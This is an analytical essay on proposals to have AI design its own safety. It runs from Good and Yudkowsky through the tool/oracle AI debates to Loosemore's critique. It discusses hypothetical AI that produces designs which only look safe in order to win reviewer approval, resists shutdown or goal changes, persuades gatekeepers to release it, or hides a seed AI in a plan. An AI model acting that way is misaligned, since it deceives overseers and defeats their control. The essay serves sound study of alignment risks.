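# Asking a self-improving AI to design its own safety: the bootstrapping argument and the "paperclip factory" failure

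## The proposal and the terms it needs

The bootstrapping argument claims that people can use a capable AI to produce a safety design that they cannot produce themselves. A safety design is a specification, method or program meant to make an AI system act as its makers intend. In its simplest form, the proposal is to build an AI that is good at AI research, ask it to write the design that will make its successor safe, and then build that successor. Nobody knows how to write such a design for a system far more capable than people, but an AI that is better at research than people might find out.

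Automated alignment research is popular among people in and around the leading AI companies who care about safety, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer reports in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). (An AI system is "aligned" with a person or group if it behaves according to their values.) *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) criticizes a version that runs in stages. Developers first build AI agents that can do experimental work on alignment. They then use those agents to assemble a safety case, which is structured evidence that a system is safe, for each new generation of agents, and they leave more of the research to the agents each time. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, the developers give them primary responsibility for the research. In both the simple version and the staged one, people eventually build a system based on work that they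 did not do and may not be able to check.

The worry is that the AI will produce safety designs that only look sound. Suppose its developers reward it whenever reviewers approve a design. A flawed design that looks sound to the reviewers then earns the same reward as a sound one, so the AI learns to produce whatever reviewers approve. If designs that only look sound are easier to produce, the developers will build the AI's successor from an unsafe design that satisfied everyone who read it.

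*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that researchers could come to believe a badly misaligned AI is safe even if none of their agents is trying to sabotage the work. Human researchers also have to please reviewers, but training shapes an AI's research more strongly for human approval. Feedback removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. This is an argument about what could happen, and how much it matters depends on how often research that looks sound is actually flawed. The name for this outcome, the paperclip factory failure, comes from the thought experiment of an AI that keeps making paperclips regardless of what anyone needs.

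### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

A seed AI is the first, human-written version of a system that goes on to improve its own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who claims the term as his own, defined it on a mailing list as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Another member asked what "understand" could mean for a program, and Yudkowsky replied in *Re: seed AI* (1999) by pointing to a longer document. The question was fair, but the definition clearly excludes a program that alters its own code at random, because such a program has no model of what the code does or which changes would help. For current systems, "design" must also include the training data and training procedure, since most of what a language model can do comes from its training.

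In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design, and the improved version carries out the next round of improvement. I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965. An AI that makes itself better at translation but not at AI research is no better equipped for the next round. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore follows Yudkowsky in reserving the term for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on tasks.

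Writers disagree about how much human involvement the term "recursive self-improvement" allows. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement in this sense has not arrived and is not inevitable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires only that AI helps with its own research and development, and that the resulting better systems help further. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similarly broad definition, in which the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, and no single program needs to rewrite itself.

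The disagreement has practical effects. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group's task was to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and its members soon realised that they had to define the term more clearly. If it covers any process in which AI speeds up some steps and people do the rest, it describes what already happens. If it means that the AI does everything except obtain hardware and approve its own proposals, people are still formally in charge. But like the approving reviewer, and with less time to read, they may lose track of what is going on and approve the next step because the AI argues that it is safe.

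Conitzer also objects to the bootstrapping argument as a whole. Fully automating alignment research seems to him a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that will do the research is itself alignment work, the last that people would do. He doubts that they can do it well while they poorly understand the scenarios that concern them. This is a strong objection, but it moves the difficulty to the first system without showing that it is insurmountable. A defender can grant that people must get the first system right and reply that a competent research assistant is easier to get right than a system far beyond human ability. The bootstrapping argument depends on that claim. Conitzer thinks that some help from capable AI is a good idea, and that an automated alignment process would be better than nothing if people are going to start the loop anyway.

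### Optimisers, goals and proxies

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible outputs or actions for those that score highest by some criterion. A route planner, for example, searches among possible routes and scores them by travel time.

The training process of a modern AI is certainly an optimiser, since it repeatedly adjusts the model in whatever direction improves a score. The finished model may or may not be one too. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, observes that reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards, typically learn to maximise the reward they expect, and that most other machine-learning systems learn to minimise some measure of error. It adds that people do not obviously choose their behaviour to maximise anything, so human-level intelligence cannot require it. The worry about safety designs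 applies either way. If training favours whatever reviewers approve, the model's designs will drift towards winning approval even if the model itself is not an optimiser.

A system's goal here means what its choices favour, which can differ from what its makers told it to do. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture transcript, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) describes a chess robot with an internal register, a slot in memory that counts the games it has won. Suppose its makers want it to win at chess and write its criterion as "make this register as big as possible". The robot can increase the register by winning games, but also by running a small subprogram that keeps adding one to it without playing any chess. While the robot is too limited to find the subprogram, it will play chess, and nobody watching it play could tell whether its goal is to win games or to increase the number in the register.

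The register is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. Omohundro's remedy is to write the criterion in terms of what should happen in the world. That is feasible for chess, because the rules settle what counts as a win, but no such rules exist for safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that the alignment properties of a sufficiently advanced AI are not directly measurable, so research on them must aim at proxies.

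Reviewers' approval is one such proxy and a score on a fixed test is another. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used fixed tests. AI agents trained particular faults out of models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear), and evaluations specified in advance determined whether a fix had worked. The paper describes this work as comparatively safe to automate, because flawed human judgement has less chance to let errors through. That seems right, since a persuasive write-up cannot change a test score. But a test covers only a sample of situations, and a model can pass every item and still misbehave outside that sample. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops tracking what it measured once someone optimises it hard, applies to tests as well as to reviewers' approval.

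### The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence

Two claims by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), are reasons not to assume that a capable enough system would understand what its makers meant and do that, even if they gave it a proxy goal.

The orthogonality thesis is that a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and this skill doesn't determine which ends a system has. His example is an AI whose sole goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. Such a system could be brilliant at surveying, robotics and logistics and use those abilities only to count sand.

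Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More important, the thesis concerns only what is possible. It does not predict which goals a given training method will produce, or how hard it would be to instil a chosen one. The thesis still raises a limited problem for the bootstrapping argument, because an AI's skill at writing safety designs does not by itself show that its goal is safety.

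Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals give a system reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding interference. The chess robot, whose goal is to play chess, has reason to prevent its own shutdown because it can't play once it is off, even though nobody gave it a goal of survival. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the same robot benefits from more computing power for its algorithms and from money, which it could use to buy chess books and hire tutors. Bostrom's list of steps that serve most goals also includes improving one's reasoning, developing better technology and keeping one's present goals intact.

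The robot has "reason" to do these things only in the sense that doing them makes its goal more likely to come about. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called such tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge like those people feel. He remarks that most people have good reason to file their tax returns, though few have a drive to do so.

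The claim holds only under certain conditions, which affect which AI systems should cause concern. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to systems whose goals extend some way into the future. A system whose goal ends with the present answer has much less to gain from staying switched on. Gathering resources makes sense only if the benefits outweigh the downsides, which they often won't for a system among rivals of similar power. The reasoning also assumes that the AI pursues its goal consistently, which Burden et al. think is open to question.

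### Three requests that sound alike

People who propose to "have the AI make itself safe" may be asking it to be safe, to write a safe design for someone else to build, or to rewrite itself to be safe. These requests can fail for different reasons.

"Be safe" is an instruction about the system's own conduct. It produces no document, so people can examine only how the system behaves afterwards. How the system responds to the instruction depends on the goal it already has. If training has given an AI the goal of following instructions as its developers meant them, the request will work. If its goal is a high rating from whoever is watching, it will behave well while someone watches. Either way, the request relies on the AI's existing goal, which a safety design should have set beforehand.

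If an AI is told to "write a safe design for someone else to build", a person can read the design, test it or reject it before it is built. This is the bootstrapping argument proper, and it is most plausible in this form because the AI's goals matter less if the person can tell a good design from a bad one. This form is also vulnerable to the paperclip factory failure, since the obvious thing to reward is the person's approval. Instrumental convergence adds a separate hazard, because an AI with goals about the future has reason to design a system that will serve those goals. Omohundro imagined a robot that cannot alter its own code and gets around this barrier by building other agents to do the forbidden computations. If such a robot were asked to design the next system, it would not need to find a way around the barrier.

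An AI told to "rewrite yourself to be safe" writes the design, installs it and then runs on it, with no person in between. The term "recursive self-improvement" tends to hide the difference between this and designing a system for someone else to build. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes explicit, the term covers both an AI that improves its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system. A company can also move gradually from one arrangement to the other. If AI agents write the design, run the training and test the result, the builder is another copy of the AI that wrote the design. Anthropic leaves open how such a process would turn out. Its models might find solutions to alignment that people have not reached, or the rare misalignment in today's models might compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

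The request for a rewrite also faces a separate obstacle, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. A system is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has reason to prevent changes to them. An AI that already has the final goal its makers hoped for can carry out the request honestly but has little need of it, while an AI with a different final goal has reason to leave that goal alone and change something less important. The argument does not apply to subgoals, which any intelligent system will revise as it learns.

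Bostrom lists cases in which a system might change even its final goals. It might change one to make a binding commitment that others can verify, or because storing part of the goal takes more resources than it is worth. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. That system would have reason to rewrite itself in earnest, but its makers would first have had to give it that goal.

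## Early versions of the proposal and the first warnings, 1965 to 2014

The bootstrapping argument is as old as the idea of recursive self-improvement. In the 1965 paper that described the idea, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. People would never need to invent anything else, he wrote, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

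On this plan, people would learn to control the machine by asking it how. The difficulty is that a machine docile enough to answer honestly and completely is already partly under control. Good's condition requires less than full safety, though, since a machine might give honest advice and still be dangerous if allowed to act on its own. Much of the later dispute was about how much people must get right in a machine before its advice on safety is worth having.

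### Yudkowsky's first design and his change of mind

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed that the AI help correct its makers' mistakes. Yudkowsky published this book-length design through the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He expected such systems to improve far beyond the human level, perhaps very quickly, so he ruled out any safety measure that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false.

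Yudkowsky began with the ideal of a perfect Friendly AI, which would do the right thing even if one of its programmers was wrong about what that was. A "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them were wrong. If a later researcher worked out a better design based on a different philosophy, the truly perfect AI would be clever enough to redesign itself to match. People would then have more reason to trust the AI's philosophy than its programmers'. Yudkowsky stressed that he was describing perfection and ignoring trade-offs, such as whether being open to philosophical argument would make an AI's morality more fragile. But he did want real systems to respond to their programmers' intentions, including how independent the programmers intended the AI to become.

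In one of his examples, two political factions on an imaginary planet fight over which side of the road people should drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. An AI that shares this aim can find out which side is safer without being told. It can do this because it already has the right aim and lacks only facts, and better facts would not help if its makers had given it the wrong aim.

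Yudkowsky also considered an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware to do it. He pointed out that everyone who hears this story recognises the behaviour as unfriendly, and suggested that an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might need no special restrictions. This answer largely assumes that an AI that understands what people object to will also avoid doing it. A 2013 post on the forum LessWrong summed up the gap between the two in its title, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

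In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that in late 2002 he realised the AI proposals he had made in 1997 would have killed him and everyone else. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed despite the risk of a fundamental mistake. He now thought those arguments had been persuasive only because of his ignorance, since someone who does not know the rules cannot estimate the penalty for breaking them. He resolved not to proceed until he positively knew it was safe.

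The essay is mainly about the 1997 proposals, but Yudkowsky adds that he still did not stop in 2001, when he had already noticed the problem of Friendly AI. He judged his 2001 design at an October 2013 meeting, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He had reached that design after about ten rounds of inventing a theory and finding out how it would fail. He said it too had turned out to be "crap", though better than what he saw other people inventing.

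A policy of waiting for positive knowledge rules out most bootstrapping, since running a powerful AI to find out how to make AI safe means going ahead without that knowledge. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so cautious developers would finish second. Another commenter replied that finishing sooner is pointless unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. A third suggested building powerful logic engines and hardware-design programs and using them to work on Friendliness before building a general AI. This modest form of bootstrapping avoids most of Yudkowsky's objection because such tools are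 much less dangerous if they go wrong.

### Asking an AI which AI to build

A more ambitious proposal came up over the years on the mailing list SL4 and then on LessWrong. Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, a frequent contributor, were among those who discussed a "philosophical AI" that could start from a person's bad theory of ethics or rational decision-making and work out a good one. Yudkowsky calls this problem "FAI-complete" in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), meaning that whoever solved it would also have solved Friendly AI, because they could ask the system which AI to build.

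Yudkowsky did not rule out a philosophical AI, since human philosophers do improve on the theories they start with, but he doubted that anyone could know its answers were correct. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves, but they understood what the program was doing to find them. Yudkowsky did not see how anyone could write a program and know it would solve a philosophical puzzle without already having the solution. The philosophical AI might therefore give the right answer to "What AI should we build?" without its makers being able to tell that it was right.

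LessWrong contributors also debated a more cautious proposal. People would first build an AI that could not rewrite its own code, and would prove that its software was safe. They would then ask it to design a more powerful successor and prove that the successor was safe. They would check the proof before building the successor, and repeat the process with each new system. The attraction is that checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. If the AI could not supply a proof, people would have no reason to trust the design and could discard it.

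Critics replied that the first AI must want to design a successor with the goals that people intended. Anyone with good reason to believe that it does has already solved much of the problem. An AI without that motive might produce code that only looked Friendly, or a proof too complicated for anyone to check. This is close to the paperclip factory failure. A defender of the proposal could answer that people should reject any proof they cannot check. That is a good answer, but people would still need a mathematical definition of "safe" to specify what the proof must show.

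### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking it to assess the Singularity Institute. In 2011 he discussed the institute's work by phone and email with one of its supporters, the programmer Jaan Tallinn, and the two edited the record together. Karnofsky expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence itself, people working with computers would surpass unaided people before computers alone did. He therefore thought better tools would probably make the institute's research obsolete before anyone built the AI it feared.

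The tool that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed most was a general AI modelled on Google Maps. The user describes a goal, which the program turns into a scoring function *U*. The program has a fixed body of data *D*, a list of possible actions, and a function *f* that predicts the outcome of each action *a*. It looks for the action with the highest *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)) and displays that action with its predicted consequences. The user can read the plan, change the goal, ask again or do nothing. Karnofsky thought only *f* had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

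Tallinn worried about *f* and proposed a test for anyone who claims to have a safe question-answering AI. The designer must explain what would prevent the AI from seizing resources to answer an extremely hard mathematical question. Karnofsky saw no reason why a program that only runs its existing algorithm on its existing hardware would do this. Whether that is reassuring depends on how *f* works internally, which neither of them could specify.

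Tallinn also argued that a short "master" program could easily turn such a tool from an oracle into a sovereign. Bostrom's then-unpublished book, *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished oracles, which answer questions, from genies, which fulfil wishes, and sovereigns, which act in the world with an open-ended mandate. The master program would query the tool for the best action, carry it out and repeat. In Tallinn's example, it keeps querying the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. It could also request improvements to the tool's own code and install them.

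Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy and that the tool would be enormously dangerous. But he thought the danger came from greedy or malicious users, who would not use research on Friendliness anyway. Tallinn replied that groups with rival systems would feel strong pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for a person. Well-meaning users face this pressure too. Developers now routinely put language models in loops much like Tallinn's and call the result an AI agent.

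They also disagreed about whether an AI would help build itself. Tallinn expected developers to use early versions to build later ones, much as programmers use a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine, to compile its own next version. Karnofsky agreed that people would make tools along the way, but he doubted that a program less intelligent than people could rewrite itself into a general intelligence, because it would need some way to score each change. A chess program can simulate games to find which changes win. For general intelligence, he thought people would first have to understand and formalise what they were trying to increase.

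Companies have since trained increasingly general systems without first formalising intelligence, which counts against that prediction. But the question of how to score a change is harder to avoid for safety. An AI improving a safety design also needs a way to tell better designs from worse ones. Karnofsky did not apply his argument to this case. He thought that a team with a Google Maps AI could use it on the institute's own questions and very quickly surpass everything the institute had done.

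Karnofsky made this case publicly the following year in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI and had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He put the probability of catastrophe above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the AI on, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them along the way. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers have proved systems secure and then discovered that the proof was wrong or that their formal definition of security had left something out.

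Yudkowsky asked what Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred capable people would all miss. He argued that what people want is complicated, but not infinitely so, and that the number of traps is finite. This is a fair challenge to Karnofsky's estimate, but it does not address his point about testing, which is also why he thought a tool would help. If a hundred experts cannot find the flaw in a design that people wrote, they have no obvious advantage with one that an AI wrote. A tool could change that by showing them its reasoning and predictions and by letting them test a set of goals safely before giving those goals to an AI that acts. Karnofsky thought that, with this help, any earlier theory of Friendliness might become irrelevant.

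He defined a tool by its instructions. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would score highest, but the agent then carries the action out, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person. Neither of the tool's steps tells it to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason for it to deceive its user. He also answered three objections he had met:

- If AI must improve itself to become powerful, people could have the process stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool.
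- If a tool needs more data, it can recommend collecting the data and explain why, without going out to get it.
- If people build agents anyway to win a race, they are ignoring ordinary caution and are unlikely to slow down for a theory of Friendliness.

Yudkowsky's reply, with contributions from Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, and Carl Shulman, concentrated on what it would take to build such a tool. No program can try every possible action. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where the consequences of every move are perfectly known, researchers took about thirty years to write a program that solves any position in at most twenty moves. A tool that outdid people at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Its answers would depend on how it searched as well as on the user's goal. In terms of Karnofsky's formula, nobody had said how to obtain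 *U*, how *f* would work, how the program would search among the actions or how it would explain the result.

The explanation matters most for the bootstrapping argument. The only justification for a Deep Blue move is a search tree of billions of positions. An AI that proposes a DNA sequence for a cancer cure may rely on a claim about protein folding that nobody can verify. After taking a dozen answers on faith, people would naturally require plans to be understandable. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI would then be choosing explanations partly for their effect on the reader. If it scores well when the reader believes true things, it may pick true statements that cause harm. If it scores well only when the outcome is good by its own measure, it may say something false to bring about that outcome.

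Karnofsky tried to avoid this by fixing the method of explanation in advance. In a comment on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. The program would compute AIXI's best policy and print it using a fixed procedure with no goals of its own. People would question the program about the policy's effects, adjust the goal until the policy looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. This way, they could make AI safe by experiment instead of working out a theory first.

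Yudkowsky answered that the procedure fails at its first step. AIXI predicts its own sensory inputs by combining a vast number of programs, and nobody knows what any of them represents. Its makers can tell it to maximise some feature of its inputs, such as the signal on a reward channel, but they have no way to give it a goal about the outside world, such as producing a safe design. He also doubted that a fixed printing procedure could make an alien plan intelligible unless some part of the system worked out which statements people would understand.

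Karnofsky was right that testing is better than relying on untested theory, and Yudkowsky had no substitute for testing. But Karnofsky's proposed test was to adjust the program until its plan "appears safe and desirable", which again uses the appearance of safety as a proxy for safety.

Yudkowsky conceded that a planning tool might turn out to be the best approach. He disputed only the claims that the idea was obvious enough to make the institute negligent for not discussing it and that it would make specialists in Friendly AI unnecessary. Karnofsky had argued that nearly all software works as a tool by default. Yudkowsky's counterexamples were computers that reallocate memory without asking, cars that adjust their own fuel mixture and trading programs that place orders in microseconds. He observed that people leave the human out whenever the drawbacks of requiring human approval outweigh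 the benefits.

### Oracle AI

An oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. Karnofsky complained that researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute treated an oracle as an agent locked in a box, with goals it would pursue if it got out. He was referring to *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Its shorter companion, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, does start from that assumption and examines what a box would achieve.

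The main danger described in the paper is that the oracle could persuade people to release it. Yudkowsky had played a boxed AI in five experiments, with a $10 reward for gatekeepers who kept him in, and three of them let him out. A much more capable system could offer to end poverty or disease, or hand over brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. A safety design it produced could contain such a flaw.

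The paper still defends oracles as safer than AI that acts freely. People with opposed political and religious views would have to give different values to an AI that ran things on their behalf, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately, which is a much shorter specification. Its makers can also limit the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that manipulation takes longer, and reset it after each question to make long-term plans harder. But the bootstrapping argument needs the oracle to produce a safety design, which requires long, detailed answers that give it more room to manipulate.

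Another precaution is to ask only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time. After the oracle has answered, they pick a random sample of its answers and check each one exhaustively, so the oracle cannot predict which answers they will check. If they checked 1,000 answers and found no errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below about 0.3 per cent, since an oracle with a higher rate would pass less than one time in twenty.

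This low rate applies only to questions like those in the sample. People might be unable to answer a question about how to make a far more capable successor safe, even with plenty of time, and an oracle with its own goals would have unusual reason to mislead them about it. People could ask several oracles with different designs and motives and keep them from communicating, so that a lie would succeed only if all of them happened to tell the same one. This would expose uncoordinated deception but would do less to catch an honest mistake that all the oracles share.

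The paper presents giving the oracle the right motives as the most promising approach, but says a complete solution would be a Friendly AI, so a completely trustworthy oracle would come too late to help people solve that problem. A partly trustworthy one could still be useful. The paper argues that even imperfect control of motives makes a good outcome more likely when people combine it with a box and random checks.

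### The 2013 conversation

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met in October 2013 to argue about MIRI's strategy. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, was also there, as was Dario Amodei, who had joined the 2011 phone call and later co-founded Anthropic. Early in the meeting, Yudkowsky addressed the bootstrapping argument almost directly. He said he did not know of any technique for getting a powerful "cognitive engine", built of arbitrary parts, to produce a Friendly AI. He said it might be possible, but he thought counting on it was too optimistic.

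He made an exception for proofs. If a subsystem produces a mathematical proof that others can check, its makers need not care where the proof came from, as long as the subsystem is not a hostile superintelligence that could break out. He was much more nervous about systems that produce policies directly, by trying many variants in simulation and keeping the one that worked best. Steinhardt thought there was a wide range between these extremes, and that people could use a system's suggestions without treating them as authoritative.

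Karnofsky said he thought Friendly AI was so hard that people had essentially no chance without a better tool, and that it might remain almost impossible even with one. He said the right place to work on the philosophical problems was a future laboratory where researchers could experiment on a real AI. Yudkowsky feared that success in such a laboratory would not carry over, because a superintelligence would face situations that its makers had never been able to test. He would trust the next draw from a well-mixed barrel after a thousand good ones, but the superintelligence's behaviour in those situations would not be a draw from the same barrel.

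In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Amodei then asked whether people could catch a dangerous plan by questioning the AI about it. Yudkowsky imagined people asking for the design of a protein facility to cure malaria. The design works, but it also contains a small seed AI that helps to achieve the same goal. The first AI openly labels this component a "malaria curing efficiency modulator", but people give up on the explanation because it is too hard to follow. Amodei replied that the future with the small AI would eventually look very different from the future without it, so people who asked for long-range predictions ought to notice. Yudkowsky said this might work, unless somebody had restricted the AI's predictions to one year because an AI without long-term plans seemed safer.

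Steinhardt found this objection strange, and it does depend on an unlucky choice. Yudkowsky raised it because everyone proposed different safeguards and some of them conflicted. He complained more generally that people kept addressing one dangerous instrumental goal at a time, when a sufficiently capable system would have a hundred.

Steinhardt also suggested asking what the AI believed about the world in twenty years. Yudkowsky replied that it might predict the Earth's destruction by tiny machines and give a twenty-page explanation. Amodei said that people should then reject the plan and redesign the AI or switch it off. Yudkowsky asked what they should do if the AI also predicted destruction if they switched it off. Amodei said he would switch it off anyway unless he was very confident in its concepts, values and honesty. Steinhardt concluded that without such confidence, it was already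 dangerous to use the AI as an oracle. This is a more demanding form of Good's condition, in which people can act on an alarming answer only if they have independent reasons to trust the system that gave it.

Yudkowsky thought an oracle with no goals at all might be possible and safe, but would take about fifty years longer to build than a Friendly AI. He expected people and AIs to build advanced AI together, and did not see how a system without goals could help to design itself. His objection surprised Amodei. Amodei and Steinhardt pointed out that programmers already got help from tools without goals, such as compilers and proof assistants (programs that help people write and check proofs). The disagreement was partly about how much of the work ordinary tools could do before it needed a system that plans.

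Amodei eventually concluded that the dispute centred on transparency, meaning how well people can see what a system is doing internally and why. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. He was pessimistic because AI researchers usually found a method that worked and only then tried to understand it. If understanding was hard, they gave up and used the method anyway. Steinhardt thought getting a system to work and understanding it were more closely linked, since people must understand a system to some extent to debug it. Large language models have mostly followed the pattern Yudkowsky described, with companies putting them into wide use while researchers could still explain little of what happens inside them.

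## Whether an AI that could design safety would choose to

The early disputes kept returning to how much people must get right in an AI before it can help them make AI safe. One answer is that they need to get very little right, because an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would know what they meant. This argument from capability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI capable enough to threaten people understands what they mean when they ask for something.
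2. An AI that understands a request can fulfil it.
3. So people need only tell such an AI to be safe, or to write a safe design.

The first premise is plausible. An AI that could outmanoeuvre people would have to predict what they will say and do, which it could hardly do if it misread ordinary sentences. The second premise is weaker. A mathematics student can understand a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis without being able to prove it, and writing a safety design may be hard in the same way.

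Even if the AI could design its own safety, the bootstrapping argument's conclusion does not follow, because the premises don't establish that the AI would use that ability as people asked. A common defense of the argument assumes that an AI's makers can get it to follow any instruction it understands, but nobody has explained how. According to this defense, an AI that does not understand "be safe" is too stupid to be a threat, and if it does understand, its makers can simply have it follow the instruction.

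### Loosemore and the dopamine drip

Richard Loosemore made a more careful argument in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He started from a scenario Gary Marcus described in the *New Yorker* in 2012, which Loosemore called the Maverick Nanny. In it, an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Most people would think a person insane for proposing to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why the same proposal should be consistent with superintelligence when it comes from a machine.

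Loosemore thought that people who tell such stories assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Their AI cannot consider that its reasoning went wrong, even when its own programmers protest that its conclusion is a mistake. But an AI as intelligent as its makers would know that its concepts have vague boundaries, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that it often has to cut short a search that might have led to a different conclusion. It would therefore be acting as if its reasoning were infallible while knowing that it isn't. Loosemore doubted that such a system could ever become superintelligent, since it would presumably have ignored inconvenient evidence throughout its development. The conference version of the essay, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, dismisses all such scenarios as logically incoherent.

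Kaj Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) illustrates the point with an AI in training. Its programmer asks it to put a red block on a green block, turn off the lights and write a sonnet, and then asks increasingly open-ended questions. Each task requires the AI to work out what the programmer has in mind. An AI that discarded enough context to confuse happiness with a dopamine drip would have failed long before anyone gave it power over the world, perhaps by writing the sonnet when asked to move the block. Sotala, who had previously argued MIRI's side of the question, accepted this criticism of its standard examples.

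Loosemore also proposed a safeguard called "checking code", which would compare each plan with what the programmers say they intended and stop the plan if the two didn't match. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and thought it an extremely good idea, but he warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore replied that an AI required to check before acting would have to check before rewiring anyone's brain.

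That is a good reply, because "ask before you act" is a different instruction from "make us satisfied". But the programmers can approve only what the AI tells them about, so the designers would still have to define which actions need approval and what counts as a fair description of a plan.

The essay ends with its own bootstrapping argument. Loosemore contrasted AI that reasons by strict logic towards explicit goals with what he called "swarm relaxation", in which many simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints. He thought human minds work this way. He predicted that anyone who came close to building the logical kind would enlist it to help redesign itself. It would report the contradiction in its reasoning and recommend a swarm design because it predicted that it would otherwise become more unstable, without considering human values.

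This gives the AI a reason to help even if its makers did not give it good goals. But a more stable and consistent system could also pursue a bad goal more effectively. Loosemore expected the checking code to have final control over every plan after the redesign. That would follow only if the AI already sought its programmers' approval, in which case its makers had already given it an important part of a good goal.

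A commenter on Loosemore's essay put the central objection in terms of two definitions of benevolence. Suppose programmers build an AI to maximise B001, their formula for benevolence, but what people actually mean is B002. A superintelligent AI may discover the difference, but the commenter asked why that would make it switch to B002. Another reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, agrees that the doctrine is "completely crazy" but says the danger doesn't depend on it. The AI can revise its beliefs whenever the evidence changes, but those beliefs may have little to do with what it cares about.

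Loosemore answered that he was discussing an AI that sincerely tries to make people happy and comes to believe that the drip achieves this. His argument works well for that AI, because it has made a factual error that its other abilities should have prevented. The argument does not work for an AI whose goal was dopamine all along, because that AI can agree with its programmers that the drip is not what they wanted and still go ahead without contradicting itself.

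### An oracle that could answer the question

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), an essay on oracle AI, Yudkowsky had already considered an AI that people ask for a safe design. The essay begins with the common suggestion that a system that only answers questions needs no goals. Yudkowsky replied that it needs at least the goal of answering them, because it has to choose what information to gather, which methods to try and which of countless possible responses to give. Someone who looks at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything, but they bought the watch and learned in infancy to turn their head to look at things.

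Researchers call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it fully would be as hard as building a general AI. Translation was a standard example, because translating any text as well as an expert seems to require an expert's knowledge of the world. The term "FAI-complete" follows the same pattern. Yudkowsky later used it for the philosophical AI, and in *Dreams of Friendliness* he applied it to any oracle that can answer the question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?"

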